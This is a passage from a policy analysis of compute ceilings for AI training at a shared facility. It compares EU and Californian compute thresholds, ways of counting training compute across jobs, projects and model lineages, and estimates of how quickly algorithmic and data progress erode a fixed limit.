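A low ceiling would be much easier to enforce on chips inside a shared facility than on chips outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring inside declared sites to work even at low limits, though at a higher cost, because inspectors can check each chip. But a strict ceiling inside the facility would achieve little if members could train larger models in containers outside it.

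### Thresholds in law

The EU uses two fixed thresholds. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider, the company legally responsible for the model, must then document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Under the AI Act itself, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings heavier duties, but the provider can challenge that presumption. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

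The Commission considers what a model does as well as how much compute its training used. A model built for a narrow task, such as forecasting the weather or playing chess, isn't general-purpose even if its training exceeds 10²³ FLOP. Evo 2 probably wouldn't qualify as general-purpose either, because it works with DNA.

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

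California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

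In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. No federal law has replaced the compute thresholds in the revoked 2023 executive order, which included a lower threshold for biological models.

The European and Californian thresholds would be loose if used as ceilings. A facility that refused runs above Europe's 10²⁵ FLOP would prevent anyone from repeating GPT-4's training, but it would allow the training of DeepSeek-V3, Switzerland's Apertus and every known biology model. A ceiling at California's 10²⁶ FLOP would also allow GPT-4's training and everything Cursor did to build Composer 2.5.

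### The EU's one-third rule

The EU also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result. Under the July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission reasons that a change this large is likely to alter the model's capabilities or risks significantly. If the original model poses no systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

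Many developers don't publish their training compute. A company modifying a model whose training compute it doesn't know and can't estimate uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The higher figure is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so a company could modify a leading closed model using as much compute as V3's pretraining and still not count as its provider.

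The rule separates fine-tuning from frontier training poorly because its threshold rises with the base model's training compute. For a base model trained with 10²³ FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, enough to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 four times. For Grok 4 it would be 1.7 × 10²⁶, eight times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore allows larger modifications to stronger models, although for safety there is more reason to restrict additions to strong models than to weak ones.

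The table below applies the rule to four adaptation jobs as if an outside company had done each one. But DeepSeek modified its own model to make R1, so the rule would not have covered that job.

| Job | Base model's FLOP | One-third line | FLOP added | Under the EU rule | Under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on 1 billion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | Not a provider | No permission needed |
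| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²³ | Not a provider | At the limit or forbidden |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | Not a provider | Forbidden |
| Composer 2.5, all of Cursor's training | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Provider | Forbidden |

The EU rule covers only Composer 2.5 and misses both reinforcement learning runs that produced models comparable to OpenAI's o1. Its ratio is more reasonable for the Commission's own purpose, assigning responsibility for documentation, because a small change to a well-documented model leaves most of the original documents accurate.

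The rule also depends on what the modifier knows. If Meta had not disclosed Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, a company that couldn't estimate it would have to use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold that applies when the figure is public. An applicant to a shared facility would have a reason to claim a high training compute figure for its base model, and the operator could not easily check it.

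A fixed limit on added compute, such as the 10²³ FLOP in MIRI's draft, avoids both problems because it is the same for every base model. A facility could also require each job to satisfy the one-third rule, but that rule would be the stricter of the two only for base models trained with less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which the facility has least reason to worry about.

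## What should count toward the limit: a job, a project or a model's whole history?

To apply a compute limit, an operator has to decide which computations to add together. It could count one job, all the jobs a project runs in a year, all the training anyone has added to a model, or every computation in the model's history. The same work can be well below the limit on one count and hundreds of times above it on another.

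Suppose a university project adapts Llama 3.1 405B in ten jobs of 2 × 10²² FLOP. Each job covers about 8 billion tokens and takes about 14,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so one of the UK's larger open-access awards would cover all ten. Suppose also that the computing facility uses the limits in MIRI's draft, which requires approval for further training of an existing model above 10²² FLOP and forbids it above 10²³.

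| Unit of account | FLOP counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each job | 2 × 10²² | All ten jobs can go ahead with approval |
| All the project's jobs | 2 × 10²³ | The project has to stop after five jobs |
| Training added to one model, if each job continues from the last | 2 × 10²³ | The project has to stop after five jobs |
| Training added to one model, if the jobs make ten separate versions | 2 × 10²² per version | All ten jobs can go ahead with approval |
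| The model's whole ancestry | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | The first job is already over the limit |

With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the university could finish the project on every count except ancestry.

### Counting each job

Counting compute by the job requires only the scheduler's records and burdens only teams with a very large single run. It stops anyone who tries to train a frontier model in a single job.

A per-job limit doesn't stop anyone who is willing to split the work. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at that moment, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of progress. A later job can load the checkpoint and continue training. Four jobs of 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP each would pretrain DeepSeek-V3, and none would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

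An operator can treat a job that resumes on Monday from Friday's checkpoint as part of the same run. The decision is harder if the university trains its model on case law in March and then trains the result on tax law in June. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, but this definition includes no test for when consecutive jobs count as one run.

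The definition does include large hyperparameter searches, where a developer trains many versions with different settings and usually keeps the best. If the university's ten jobs were such a search, an inspector could treat them as one run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and forbid it. Ten consecutive jobs on unrelated subjects might count as ten permitted runs, even though they would put ten times more training into the final model than the search would.

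### Counting a project's jobs

An applicant can't get around a project budget by splitting a run into several jobs, whatever the jobs are called. Public facilities already keep most of the necessary records, because they charge each project for the hours it uses.

The budget misses work that is split across projects or periods. If it reset every January, the university could run five jobs in December and five more in the new year. Two teams could also apply separately and pass a checkpoint between them, so the operator would need to know who is behind each application and which model each job starts from.

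A project budget mainly burdens groups that run many small experiments. A thousand runs of 10²⁰ FLOP add up to 10²³, although none produces a model that anyone would worry about. The average EuroHPC project gets enough computing time for about 10²³ FLOP, so a budget at that level would constrain a lot of ordinary science. A facility would probably have to set its project budget well above its per-run ceiling. But if the budget is ten times the ceiling, one project can run ten consecutive jobs at the ceiling.

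### Counting all training added to a model

The operator could instead count all the compute added to a model, no matter who added it. If a hospital consortium had already added 9 × 10²² FLOP to a model and published the result, the university could add only 10²² more before reaching the limit. This catches teams that take turns training the same model. It also makes the last team responsible for staying under the limit, though that team may know nothing about the earlier work.

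The operator has to count compute separately for each line of descent. Thousands of people have fine-tuned Llama models, and if the operator added up the compute for all their versions, the first few teams would use up everyone's allowance.

To keep such a count, the facility would need a register of every model it trains. For each model, it could store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file, and compare it with the fingerprints of files that applicants upload. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so the facility would also have to compare the parameters themselves. The register would still omit training done elsewhere, including on the small clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

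Another weakness is that a developer can merge separately trained versions of a model. The simplest method is to average the parameters of models that started from the same base, which takes very little computation. The university could make ten versions at the facility, average them on its own computers, and obtain one model that draws on all ten jobs. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the training unique to each version. That gives 2 × 10²³ FLOP of added training, but the operator would first have to learn about the merger.

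Erben and colleagues are more lenient towards developers who combine existing models into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. If a developer combined ten models that had each taken 10²⁵ FLOP, they would record 10²⁵, the figure for the largest model, instead of the total of 10²⁶. They accept that developers could hide compute this way but say there is no evidence that it will become common. A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to try it than a reporting duty. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a team could train ten models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, combine them, and register the result at 9 × 10²³.

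EU practice combines two of these units. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a model's life starts with its large pretraining run and includes everything its provider later does to it, so the provider's own additions accumulate. When an unrelated company modifies the model, the one-third rule counts only that company's modification.

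An earlier draft was stricter. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* (2025), the draft set a cut-off of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifications, which each of the university's jobs would have exceeded. A company whose fine-tuning took a model beyond 10²⁵ FLOP in total would also have taken on the duties for systemic risk. If the original developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company added 2 × 10²⁴, the second company would have had those duties. Under the final guidelines it doesn't even become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute.

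### Counting the whole ancestry

All three counts so far ignore the compute behind the base model, which is often the main reason a fine-tuned model is strong. A 2023 proposal would include it, with two thresholds for which it doesn't suggest numbers. Inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower threshold, and runs above the upper one would be forbidden by default.

The total would cover every computation in a run's causal history, back to September 2021. The operator would start with the job itself, then add the training of the base model and of any model that may have written some of the training data. It would repeat this for each model it added until it reached the cut-off date.

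Suppose the university's data included some worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The operator would add all of R1's training compute, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then ask which models had written any of R1's training data. The proposal makes no reduction for small contributions, so one solution would add the same amount of compute as a million solutions.

Under a safe harbour, an applicant doesn't have to account for any inputs if the model's parameters start as random numbers and all its data provably existed before September 2021. Data that old contains little text written by AI, because it predates the release of ChatGPT by more than a year. The pieces of old data also have to be in random order. Otherwise an applicant could cut old text into single words and rearrange them into anything a newer model had written.

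The safe harbour would help some scientists. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on records that end in 2017, so only the training run itself would count. But the rule has a gap, because an applicant could use a frontier model to pick the most useful old documents. Every document would pass the test, even though the selection would depend a good deal on the frontier model's training.

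A ceiling that counts a model's whole history is unworkable for fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was already 38 times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the university couldn't fine-tune it at all. Nearly every other strong open-weight model is also over that limit. To allow even the smallest job on Llama 3.1 405B, the facility would have to raise the limit above 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would also let anyone train a model from scratch with as much compute as GPT-4.

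The rule on training data applies even more broadly. Chatbots may have written much of the text now on the web, and training GPT-4 alone took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A student who trained a tiny model from scratch on last year's web pages could therefore exceed the limit. The operator would also need compute figures that most developers of closed models don't publish.

It makes more sense to ask about a model's earlier training on the application form than to count it toward the limit. The operator can then examine a job that starts from a base model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP more closely than one that starts from a 10²² FLOP model, while applying the ceiling only to the added training.

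### Synthetic data, experiments and helper models

Whichever unit a facility chooses, it also has to decide which kinds of compute to count. The European Commission uses two definitions. For most general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

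Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their study was written for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

| Computation | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data that stays private | Counts, including rejected samples | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data |
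| Generating training data that anyone can access | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a separate model whose outputs teach this one | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the two models train together |
| Merged models | Includes the compute behind all the combined parameters | Counts a shared base once and adds the rest |

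Synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, makes the biggest difference. Suppose the university had another 405-billion-parameter model write the data for one job and kept the best tenth. It would have to generate about 80 billion tokens to keep 8 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, that would take about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than three times the compute of the training job. The Commission's wider count would give 8.7 × 10²² FLOP for the job, while Erben and colleagues would still count 2 × 10²². If the university kept only one sample in twenty, the Commission's total would pass 10²³ FLOP.

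The Commission includes rejected samples because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. A recital in the AI Act supports this reading by listing synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the recital but see practical problems. A developer can store synthetic data and reuse it for many models, and an auditor often can't tell whether a text came from an AI, let alone which one. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset built with 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.

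A shared facility is better placed than a European regulator to count synthetic data, because it can meter the compute used to generate data on its own chips. But if it counted that compute toward the limit, applicants could generate their data elsewhere or buy it. They could also use the Commission's exemption for public data by publishing the dataset before training on it. Counting synthetic data would therefore burden open, well-documented projects more than evasive ones.

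Both sets of rules leave out experiments whose only lasting result is what the researchers learned. This is a large exemption, since final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. It suits a law that classifies finished models, but a facility has to count a job's compute toward the limit before anyone knows whether the job will succeed. If the facility later subtracted failed runs, an applicant could declare a run a failure and keep the checkpoint. It would be safer to count every job as it runs and set the project's limit high enough to allow for experiments.

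The Commission also excludes the calculations that developers repeat to save memory. An operator who meters chips would have to subtract these, which can be a quarter of a job's operations. Counting them and telling applicants in advance would be simpler.

The two tolerances in these rules don't suit a ceiling. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of a model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 38 times the compute of the university's entire project. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an applicant could declare 8 × 10²² FLOP for a job that used 1.04 × 10²³.

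Small additions can matter too. A stage of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI's version of Llama. This stage used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the base model's compute and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this gain marginal, but they warn that similar methods can greatly improve a specific ability with little compute, and they would let regulators ask for a full account.

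### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a problem are called rollouts. Generating them is the same operation as ordinary use of the model, but the compute should still count toward the limit because the training run can't proceed without them and each batch depends on what the model has learned so far.

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much a narrower count can miss. Erben and colleagues estimate that the program used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. An operator who counted only the learning would have recorded about 0.2% of the total.

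Rollouts usually take up a smaller share of the compute for language models. They accounted for about a quarter of the compute in DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. If a developer trained the model on only one attempt in ten, rollouts would make up more than three quarters of the total. Scher and colleagues name reinforcement learning and self-play in their definition of a training run. The Commission's guidelines don't mention rollouts, but its wider count probably covers them as private training data.

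### Inference and longer thinking

None of these training counts includes ordinary inference. Erben and colleagues note that the people who use a model are often not its developers, so a threshold aimed at developers should not count that use.

On the Commission's wider count, inference belongs in the total if its output is later used to train a model. Suppose the university has a model solve a million problems in May. That computation is only inference if the university files the answers, but it becomes synthetic data generation if the university trains a model on them in June. A facility following this rule would have to keep records of large batches of inference and check later applications against them.

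Besides reasoning for longer, a model can gain from extra inference by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

For a model with 405 billion parameters, 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The university could attempt roughly 2,500 problems this way with the compute of one of its training jobs, and the operator would still have recorded no training compute.

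Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked US order do not address inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. That would bring a model trained at MIRI's ceiling up to the level of one at California's threshold. The figures are illustrative, and a hundredfold reduction is unlikely to hold for every task. Repeated attempts help most when someone can recognise the right answer, as with a computer program that can be tested, and much less with an essay or a medical judgement.

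Adding inference to the training total would not fix this. A hospital that processed a billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model would use 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP daily and pass 10²² in about ten weeks, but the model would be no more capable. A limit on inference would need its own number and probably its own unit, such as compute per task or, as in Aguirre's cap, operations per second.

Some of the tools for enforcing such a limit are available. Ansari reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. None is adequate against a capable state that runs its own chips. Enforcement would be easier at a shared facility, where the operator controls the chips and mainly has to watch the users.

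## How fast do better algorithms and data wear down a fixed limit?

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow stronger models each year as algorithms and data improve. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the compute needed for a given capability probably falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year. At those rates, developers could train a model as strong as Grok 4 within the ceiling after 1.5 to 9 years.

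An improvement is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the FLOP needed for the same performance. If an old method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given test score and a new one takes 2.5 × 10²³, the new method has a gain of 4. Better training data is measured the same way as a better algorithm. The annual rate r combines all the improvements that developers adopt in a year. At r = 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year takes 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

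The rate covers only training. Running a finished model also becomes cheaper, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes about a threefold fall in cost each year to better algorithms. That figure comes from the prices companies charge for using models, so an operator can't use it to judge how far a training ceiling has eroded.

### The erosion formula

Suppose a capability takes F FLOP to train today. After t years it takes F/rᵗ, and it fits under a ceiling C once F/rᵗ has fallen to C. Solving for t gives:

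t = ln(F/C) / ln(r)

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is 500 times a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run within the ceiling could match Grok 4's capability after ln 500 / ln r years. That is about 5.7 years at r = 3, 2.7 years at r = 10 and 1.5 years at r = 60.

An error in F matters much less than an error in r. Using the lower estimate of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 shortens the time at r = 3 from 5.7 years to 5.3. But Grok 4 may be a poor starting point, because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for the performance it achieved. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. The table gives the time from each model's release for several models.

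| Model | Approximate training FLOP | Years at r = 3 | Years at r = 10 | Years at r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, including V3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so even at r = 3 a team should by now be able to match both with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching them does little harm, since people could keep using the originals. But nobody knows what F would be for the much stronger models that MIRI's draft is meant to prevent. Each tenfold increase in F adds 2.1 years at r = 3 and one year at r = 10.

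The formula also assumes that r stays constant and applies equally to runs of every size. Neither assumption is safe.

### Estimates from released models

The threefold rate in MIRI's draft comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results from tests of how well language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English writing. They had enough information to use 231 of the models. To these they fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more effective at a steady yearly rate. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an r of about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

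Extended over nine years, this trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't show even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warn that their results don't show that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one. The study covers only pretraining, so it excludes reasoning models and other post-training advances.

The estimate is also weak because developers with the most compute tend to have the best methods, so the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill, an AI researcher, showed that this could bias the estimate substantially in either direction. Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating, because the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

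Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, published a much higher estimate in December 2025. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that successively set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median drop across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Epoch AI lists his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

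Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make a rate in this range plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly a 40-fold improvement per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run, so some of the compute saved in training is spent at inference instead.

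Critics replied that Scher's results are too scattered to trust easily. One score level gave a rate of about 2 and another gave 30,000. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3, whose score Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Algorithms and data don't improve tenfold in a week, so the line mostly reflects how inefficient Grok 3's training run was. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, his weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16.

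Scher's result therefore doesn't depend on those two models, but other objections remain. Developers of later models may have trained them with these benchmarks in mind, and the compute figures generally leave out post-training. Scher and his main critic disagree less than it first appears, because the critic also thought a factor of 3 was too low and forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year.

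Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale covering 179 models. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, where the methods should be nearly identical. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

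r = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Only three model families had enough data, each a version of Meta's Llama with four models. Llama 2 alone gives an r of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their capability, the central estimate rose from 6 to 9. Learning from a stronger model can make a small run look very efficient, and they left out models known to have done this. They also assumed that k never changes, so a method that makes compute more productive would distort the result.

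In February 2026, Ho reviewed all this work for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His guess is higher than most pretraining estimates because it includes post-training. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his answer could change from day to day, but he thinks it's unlikely that so many methods would find rapid progress by chance.

### Scale-dependent improvements

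An r of 10 would mean a million-fold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. That is hard to believe, because the two models don't differ that much in design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing gains.

They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all of today's chatbots. They replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which determines how a model's units respond to their inputs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate saved less than 5% of compute. The largest gains came from a better training procedure and from a change in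 how the model keeps its internal values stable, each reducing compute by a factor of a little under 2.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the components gives 3.43, but a Transformer with the older versions of all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Everything Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and they estimated that other published improvements would add less than another 10-fold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

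Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which process text in sequence. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In their later fits, ten times more compute removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of an LSTM's, so the gap widens as runs grow.

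The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Developers following a 2020 rule built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, and researchers at DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. The mistake added little to the compute needed for small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it raised compute needs nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

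The estimated total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for 846-fold and the corrected rule for nearly 10-fold, leaving only about 2.5-fold for everything else. Much of the apparent progress after 2017 therefore came from using the same improvements in larger and larger runs.

This conclusion rests on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and took three days on eight older NVIDIA chips (V100s). No run went much above 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. The comparison is at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Grok 4's compute is 2,500 times the comparison level.

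Small errors in the slopes grow large over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues first reported a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023 and later revised it to 3,360-fold. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, holding the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because developers haven't spent years tuning them for large runs as they have with Transformers.

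Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2, but two studies found gains of 7 and 20, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites these studies in its 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

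### Why a hard cap might last longer

A cap would stop runs from growing, which would remove the part of r that comes from that growth. Forethought calculates that if all runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7.

A 13-month doubling time corresponds to an r of 1.9. At that pace, training runs under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 9.7 years to reach Grok 4's capability, compared with 5.2 years if the doubling time were 7 months. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggested, and that this weakens the case for also restricting research.

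Even the 13-month figure may be too fast, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Developers made that switch long before they trained today's frontier models, so they cannot use it again to match those models with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on which older model is the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, progress appears to run at 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is zero when measured against ordinary Transformers because the gain stays at twofold.

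The experiments left out post-training and better data, so the remaining 2.5-fold gain over eight years understates the progress possible under a cap. If that gain were all the progress, r would be about 1.12 and the ceiling would hold for more than fifty years, which is far too optimistic.

A cap could also make new scale-dependent improvements harder to notice. Forethought suggests that at very large scale, even a badly built Transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the gain is only sixfold, careless tuning could hide much of the difference. An improvement that only helps at 10²⁶ FLOP or more would probably stay undiscovered under a ceiling of 10²⁴, though it wouldn't benefit runs under that ceiling anyway.

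The danger is that researchers could find a major improvement using runs below the ceiling. Another advance as large as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, an 846-fold gain, would close the 500-fold gap between the ceiling and Grok 4. Past averages are a poor guide to when such an advance might come. Forethought accepts that scale dependence makes any forecast from history less reliable and could be a reason to expect either slower or faster progress.

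### Better data at a fixed size of run

Scale-dependent algorithms can't explain all the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before its review, although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the likelier cause. Millidge (2025) argues this most fully in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter their text heavily and have models write much of it for the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that progress in the algorithms themselves is speeding up, including new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

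If Millidge is right, a cap on compute gives less protection, because a developer can improve a dataset without making the run larger. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tests Millidge's claim. The experiments combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that size, the newest dataset had a 12-fold compute-equivalent gain over the oldest, while the newest training method had a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

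This is good evidence that progress continues when runs stop growing, but at a rate much slower than tenfold a year. The true rate under a cap could be higher, because the experiments left out text written by models and other new sources of data. It could also be lower, because small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, while large models can tolerate a lot of low-quality text. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, which limits how much better selection can make them.

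A reproduction of GPT-2 points to a similar rate. *nanochat*, a public training program, matched GPT-2's results in 2026 for $73. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI had paid about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Much of that saving came from cheaper chips and better use of them, neither of which reduces the FLOP count. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, and *nanochat* takes eight H100s about three hours. Assuming 40% utilisation for both, compute fell from about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.4 × 10¹⁹, a 28-fold drop over seven years, or about 1.6-fold a year.

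In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report a faster rate for the same period. They say algorithmic progress made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Some of that gain may not have reduced the number of operations, because training time also falls when better software keeps the chips busier.

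All of these small runs are far below 10²⁴ FLOP. The most useful comparison near the ceiling is between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI says gpt-oss-20b took the same amount but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. From the size of the improvement, Epoch AI calculates an r between 2 and 5. One pair of models on one exam can't settle the question, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned from stronger models. But the comparison is useful because both models used the same compute, near the ceiling, and because it includes gains from better data and post-training.

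| Estimate | Evidence | r | Years until a 10²⁴ ceiling admits Grok 4's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 3.5 |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Review of earlier estimates | 10 | 2.7 |
| Forethought | Runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 9.7 |
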